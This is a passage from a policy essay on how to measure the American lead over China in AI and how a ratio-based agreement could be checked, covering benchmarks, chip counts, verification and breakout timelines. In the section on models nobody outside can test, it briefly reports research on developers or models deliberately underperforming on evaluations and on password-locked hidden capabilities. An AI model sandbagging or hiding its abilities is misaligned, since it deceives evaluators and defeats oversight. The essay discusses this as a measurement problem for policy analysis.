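| 10% | 58% | 48 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. On an easy test both models get nearly everything right, so the gap almost disappears. Researchers call such a test saturated. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100 per cent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 96 or 97, so these tests are almost no help in judging which is better. LiveBench scores in the low 80s are further from the maximum, so saturation probably doesn't fully explain the small gap there. V4 Pro may really be close on that kind of question and further behind on long programming or hacking tasks.

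By late November, a different set of tests showed nearly the opposite. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a gap of 28 per cent. Some of the change since October is probably real, because American companies had released better models, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article suggests, as a forecast, that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies prevent copying. The latest measurement it reports, from Epoch, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

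Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't settle these disagreements. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by roughly 58 points a month on CAISI's scale, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress, but the choice of tests changed the estimate for that model by six months.

### What a month is worth

When AI progresses faster, a lead of the same number of months is a larger gap in capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about 15 points a year. Epoch AI later calculated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. At 15 points a year, a four-month lead is a gap of 5 points. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would be 10 points.

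Before April 2024 the best score was rising by about 8 points a year, so a seven-month lead equaled less than 5 points. The score has risen faster since then, and the same lead now equals nearly 9 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. If China stays 8 points behind while progress doubles from 15 points a year to 30, its lag falls from 6.4 months to 3.2, and an official who saw only the months would think the lead was shrinking. UK AISI measured a fall in the hacking lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Faster progress could explain some of that fall, since the best models were improving quickly over the same period.

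Measured gaps don't exactly match the conversion between points and months. In early 2026 Epoch AI found a gap of four months and 8 points between open and closed models, but at 15 points a year, 8 points is more than six months. Epoch's stricter definition gives a gap of six months, which fits much better. An earlier Epoch comparison found a gap of three months and 7 points, so the gap grew by a third in months but only a seventh in points.

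A government therefore has to choose the unit that suits its purpose. Months are the right unit for judging whether there is time to repair computer networks before a rival can attack them, or how long a leader can safely slow down. Military planners need the gap in capability to know how much better the other side's AI is. For that purpose, a minimum lead set in months would have to change whenever progress sped up.

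### Computing power and chips

Measures of compute indicate what a country could build next. They can give earlier warning than benchmarks because a developer must obtain chips before training a model on them. They also favour the United States much more than benchmarks do, though the ratios vary enormously.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1. Kahl's more recent shares of 70 and 10 per cent give a ratio of 7 to 1. Anthropic cites an estimate of 11 to 1. It also cites a separate analysis of company plans, according to which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, or ratios of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1. Anthropic does not name either study, and it has an interest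 in both figures because it is an American developer that wants tighter export controls.

These ratios need not contradict each other. The 11 to 1 ratio describes the lead the United States would have if it strengthened its controls, not its present lead. The 4 per cent figure compares only Huawei's output with Nvidia's. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese firms buy, rent or smuggle. On the American side, it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The percentage can also fall while Huawei's production grows. If Huawei doubled its output while Nvidia quadrupled its own, the figure would drop from 4 per cent to 2.

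Counting chips instead of computing power makes China look stronger. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, a smaller company, planned to make 500,000 chips. The total is 1.25 million, but each chip is much weaker than one of Nvidia's best. Huawei partly compensates by wiring hundreds of chips together, which uses more electricity.

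National totals can mislead in another way, because no single developer has all of a country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have 10 per cent of the world's total. The leading American company might have 15 to 20 per cent by then, so a national advantage of 5 to 1 would shrink to 2 to 1 or less between the leading developers.

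### Adoption

Adoption measures how much a country uses its AI, which matters for economic growth and for armies. It is the hardest yardstick to reduce to a single number. The usual evidence is downloads, where Chinese models lead. Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama, once the standard choice among open models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service, according to Chan. But the developers of most of the best American models sell access to them instead of offering downloads, so download counts compare China's best models with America's second-best ones. American companies are far ahead in revenue.

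Other indicators are even easier to misread. Chan mentions that Unitree, a Chinese company, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, which shows that it can manufacture them but not how much useful work they do. Qian complains that people in Washington regularly mistake China's ambitions for achievements and generalize from single examples to the whole country. She thinks people keep believing that China is catching up, despite years of benchmarks on which it is months behind, because they can always find another measure to worry about.

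### Three chances in four of a false alarm

In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, and pointed to its first place in a test of designing web pages and other user interfaces. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

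The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the newest American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on one of the tests, which used 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models.

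A government with a floor would face this problem constantly, even with honest and unbiased estimates. Suppose the true lead is seven months, the floor is six, and the estimates have a standard error of two months, meaning that about two-thirds of them fall within two months of the truth. Given how far apart the published figures are, that may be optimistic. An estimate falls below the floor whenever it is more than one month too low, which happens 31 per cent of the time, or nearly one time in three. If the government gets four independent estimates a year, the chance that at least one is below the floor is

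1 − 0.69^4 = 0.77.

So a country that is safe all year has about three chances in four of being told at some point that it isn't.

If the government waited for stronger evidence before acting, it would be slower to notice a real problem. The last column below shows how often each rule would detect a lead that had really fallen to five months.

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarm within a year (true lead 7 months) | Real shortfall caught within a year (true lead 5 months) |
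|---|---|---|
| Any estimate below 6 months | 77% | 99% |
| Any estimate below 4 months | 24% | 77% |
| Two estimates in a row below 6 months | 23% | 77% |
| Average of all four below 6 months | 16% | 84% |

Averaging works best in this example because the errors partly cancel out. But it takes a full year, and the true lead could change by several months in that time.

A band would give the government an option between emergency measures and no action. It could take emergency measures when the estimated lead is below four months, minor precautions when it is between four and eight, and no action when it is above eight. The precautions might include repeating the tests and checking for smuggled chips. If the true lead were seven months, a single estimate would lead to precautions 62 per cent of the time and emergency measures only 7 per cent.

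Using several indicators helps only if officials decide beforehand how to combine them. If three independent measures each have a 31 per cent chance of a false alarm, requiring two of them to agree reduces the chance to 23 per cent. If any one of five such measures is enough to cause alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to 84 per cent. Qian describes something close to this in Washington, where somebody can usually find an indicator that looks bad. Combining measures that go wrong for different reasons is more useful. If a Chinese model did surprisingly well on public benchmarks while China's compute and its results on private tests had hardly changed, the most likely explanation would be that the developer had tuned the model to the benchmarks.

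No rule of this kind corrects an error that all the estimates share, and repeating a measurement with such an error makes the government more confident of the wrong answer. If every estimate is two months too low, a true lead of seven months looks like five, and the average of four estimates falls below the floor 84 per cent of the time.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Unreleased models are one likely source of error in estimates of the lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Epoch can't score a model that has too few public results. If the best unreleased American model is three months ahead of the best public one, and the best unreleased Chinese model is one month ahead of its public counterpart, a measured lead of seven months is really nine. If the Chinese company is holding back more than the American one, the true lead is shorter than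 the measured one. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed, which would make estimates from open models less and less useful.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a developer, or a model itself, might underperform on purpose. A developer can also lock a model so that it shows its full ability only after someone enters a password. CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented. This stops a developer from secretly substituting a weaker version, but it wouldn't remove a lock built into the model.

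Barnett and Scher also point out that researchers have no general way to prove what a model can't do. A test shows the least a model can do, and a better prompt or better tools may reveal more. An estimate of the lead subtracts one minimum from another, so it could be wrong in either direction. New benchmarks may not solve this, because models can improve faster than researchers can write harder questions. Governments could look for other signs, such as leading scientists who suddenly stop publishing, which might point to a secret project.

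For now, Chinese companies have good reason to show what their models can do, because they are competing for users and investors. An official target for the lead could change that. If the US government let China buy better chips whenever the measured lead passed 12 months, a Chinese developer could gain more from a poor score than from a good one.

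## Showing a rival that the lead will stop growing

A government that decides a 12-month lead is enough can keep that target private and use it only to guide its own budgets and licences. A private target needs no proof, but it can't reassure a rival, who sees only how many data centres the country is building. To reassure the rival, the government can publicly promise to stop at 12 months, but the rival has to believe the promise. The two countries could also agree on a ratio, as the naval powers did at Washington in 1922, and each would then have to check that the other was keeping to it.

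### Promises that cost something

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could do about the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI and wants to convince its rivals that it won't use the advantage to threaten their survival. It would do this for its own safety, since a frightened rival might attack first.

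A country can take on four kinds of cost to make a promise more believable. It can also offer foreclosure guarantees, which make the promise difficult or impossible to break.

| Measure | When the country pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Publicly requiring American models to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that dropping the rule would be embarrassing |
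| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making models obey that rule |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for the same research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the cost back by keeping the promise | Keeping AI chips in another country, which could seize them |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the ability to break the promise | Building weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack |

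Sunk and installment costs are weak evidence that a government is peaceful. An aggressive government would bear them just as willingly, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from not being attacked before it is strong.

Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. If an aggressive government values dominating a rival at 50 and avoiding the disgrace at 10, it will break its word. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country that dominated the world would care less about its reputation abroad.

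A more concrete penalty would be the loss of chips that the United States had placed in escrow in another country. It could use the chips remotely for as long as it kept its promise, so it wouldn't need a date for getting them back. A deposit of money would need a return date, and the United States could wait for repayment and then attack. But a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The United States might also recover the chips by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

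Patell and Guest also suggest an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Foreclosure guarantees would reassure a rival most, but they are the hardest to build. Either side could try to fool a weapon that has to detect whether its country is under attack. A missile that disables itself on crossing a border has an easier task, because it only has to detect its location. Developers could also try to build AI that refuses to help dominate other countries, but they can't yet make models refuse anything reliably. Even if they could, such a model might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse.

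### After the next election

A large future gain in power weakens all these promises because it increases the reward for breaking them and makes the penalties easier to bear. A change of leadership weakens them too. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V,

where p is the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive before it gains the advantage, c is what a conflict would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if the leader dominated it. Suppose conflict would cost the rival 20 and domination would cost it 100. It can then tolerate a 20 per cent chance. If each presidential election has a 10 per cent chance of producing an aggressive government, the risk is 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three. The promise therefore fails if it has to last through three elections, even if the rival completely trusts the current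 president.

Chip sales show how quickly Congress can move to block something a president has suggested. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that within weeks of Trump's remark about eventually selling Blackwell chips to China, congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act, a bill against such sales, into the annual defence package. The package had not yet passed, but Beijing already had good reason not to base its plans on Trump's remark.

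Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that isn't sure the United States could gain a decisive advantage or would want to use it. Such a rival needs less reassurance, and the promise has to last only until it catches up or the situation changes in some other way.

They deal with how a country uses an advantage and leave out agreements that stop anyone from gaining one. A promise to stop at 12 months limits the size of the lead, but some of their reasoning still applies. Money that the United States would spend whether or not it stopped wouldn't show that it intends to stop, but a deposit that it loses if it passes the limit might.

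If a country promises to limit the size of its lead, its rival has time to respond to a breach, because building a much larger lead takes months and the rival is still strong enough to matter during them. A country that promises only not to misuse an overwhelming advantage can break its word on the day it gets one. But exceeding a size limit would be less obvious than a first strike. Estimates of the lead in models differ by several months, so the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether the United States had passed the limit.

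A promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing would probably blame Washington if OpenAI or Google exceeded the limit.

### What inspectors could count

Nobody can measure the lead in models precisely, so an agreed ratio would have to cover something countable. The two countries could limit how many AI chips each has, or how much computing each uses for a single training run.

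New chips are the easiest to count. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

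Inspectors would then need to know where the chips were and what they were doing. Some of the possible methods exist and others are only proposals:

| Method | How far along it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres | In use | Expensive, and owners can stage a visit |
| Inspecting by video | Fairly well established | AI can fake the video |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips at short notice | Proposal | Needs a register of every chip |
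| Locating chips by signal delay | Early prototype; Nvidia is developing a version | Works only after installation |
| Detecting training from a site's power use | Shown in research | Varying the work makes training harder to spot |
| Chips that count their own operations | Proposal | No working prototype |
| Chips that enforce agreed rules | Proposal | Both countries must trust the design |

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider physical visits highly effective but describe how people can deceive the inspectors. American prosecutors accuse three men connected with Super Micro, a server maker, of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check whether the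 equipment runs.

The delay method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within ten milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. An owner could try to disguise a chip's location by using unusually fast connections or taking over one of the servers.

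Congress may soon require something like this through the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their chips are. Lawmakers have added the bill to the same defence package. The American chip industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

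Hardware that reports its own use is further from being ready. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record their operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses adapting these to check compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small processor that monitors an AI chip and can also enforce rules about what it does. The technology might take several years to develop.

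Most current work on chip location is meant for export controls, under which Americans check foreign buyers. An agreed ratio would also require China to check American data centres, without giving its inspectors a chance to steal the models inside. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the extra processor together, or that each could supply one of two processors that must give the same answer. Inspectors could also take random devices apart. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, testing one in every thousand devices would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been altered.

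Governments can already check on a rival through interviews, spies and rewards for whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think these methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, though how much depends on the loyalty of the people who know about any secret work. They expect that countries could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

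### Better algorithms and stolen models

A country could obey a limit on chips and still change the lead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

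An idea that works on eight chips may fail in a large model, so developers still need bigger, more visible experiments to find out which ideas are worth using. Scher lists 28 ways to check for banned research, including automatic reviews of companies' code and full-time auditors like those at American nuclear plants. Some aren't ready to use. They would also be far more intrusive than counting chips, so a country that only wanted to keep a fixed lead might not accept them.

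Stolen models are even harder to detect this way, because the thief doesn't need to train anything. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model from a protected system. The follower could then catch up overnight without either country's chip count changing.

### A breakout in 48 days

Suppose both countries have agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing, and one of them secretly starts a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which is over the limit. It uses 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 manages in practice. The run takes

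5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds,

or about 145 days. With 300,000 chips it takes 48 days.

The other country must detect the run and respond before it ends. Detection is fastest at a declared site whose operator claims to be serving users while secretly training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can expose most such runs within a day. Suppose the governments then take 30 days to confirm the alarm and decide what to do. If the agreement lets inspectors cut the power, they can stop the run on day 31. Otherwise, the other country might restart its own training, which takes 20 days to prepare and 48 days to complete on 300,000 chips. An undeclared site might take 90 days to find.

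| Breakout | Length of the run | Response | Response complete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 chips at a metered site | 48 days | Cut the power | Day 31 | Stopped |
| 100,000 chips at a metered site | 145 days | Train an equal model | Day 99 | 46 days to spare |
| 300,000 chips at a metered site | 48 days | Train an equal model | Day 99 | 51 days late |
| 100,000 chips at a hidden site | 145 days | Train an equal model | Day 188 | 43 days late |

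In the third case, the meter triggers the alarm on the first day, but the response still comes too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues more generally that an early alarm is valuable only if the response restores the position the other side was trying to change.

Hiding the chips is difficult but possible. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually spot a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s by its unusual cooling equipment, if the owner isn't trying to conceal it. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks ordinary. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But the run in the example would take almost four years on 10,000 chips, so for now the smallest sites are too slow to matter much.

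A country with no spare chips or buildings would also need time to prepare. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the shortest schedule for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. The other side could spot the site during that time.

These delays will shrink. If chips become twice as fast, 100,000 of them will finish the run in 72 days instead of 145. If better algorithms also halve the computing needed for the same model, the run will take 36 days. An agreement that gives enough warning in its first year may not in its third, unless the two countries keep lowering the limit or respond faster.

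An existing lead gives the leader more time to respond to a violation. If the illegal run would only bring the rival level with the leader's best model, the leader can respond 51 days late without falling behind. In one simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader pauses for 36 months while its rival secretly continues. The rival passes the leader's paused models, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after it restarts.

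The weaker country has less protection. If the United States has seven times as many chips as China, it could finish a training run in 21 days that would take China 145. China would have three weeks to detect an American breakout and respond, which is too little time to train an equal model. It would therefore have good reason to insist on strict inspections or the power to shut a site down.

### Whether AI can be counted at all

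Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that governments can count and limit. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference. They argue that governments can't inspect or cap computing time, models or engineering talent. They also expect that China would cheat while American courts made American companies obey.

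However, their own policy depends partly on counting chips. They want strict export controls on hardware and rented computing, including chips already abroad. To enforce those controls, the United States would need to know how many chips exist, who has them and where they are. An agreement could use the same information without deciding whether each use was military or civilian, much as the Washington treaty limited a battleship's tonnage regardless of its owner's plans for it.

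Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls don't depend on China's honesty. If smugglers get some chips through, China still has fewer than it wanted, whereas a treaty that China secretly broke might leave the United States worse off than it would be with no treaty. This is a serious objection to an agreement that makes the two countries equal, since even modest cheating would put the cheater ahead. It is weaker against a ratio that keeps the United States several months ahead, because China would have to close that gap first. But China would have less reason to sign an unequal agreement, and might come to resent it as Japan resented its 60 per cent.
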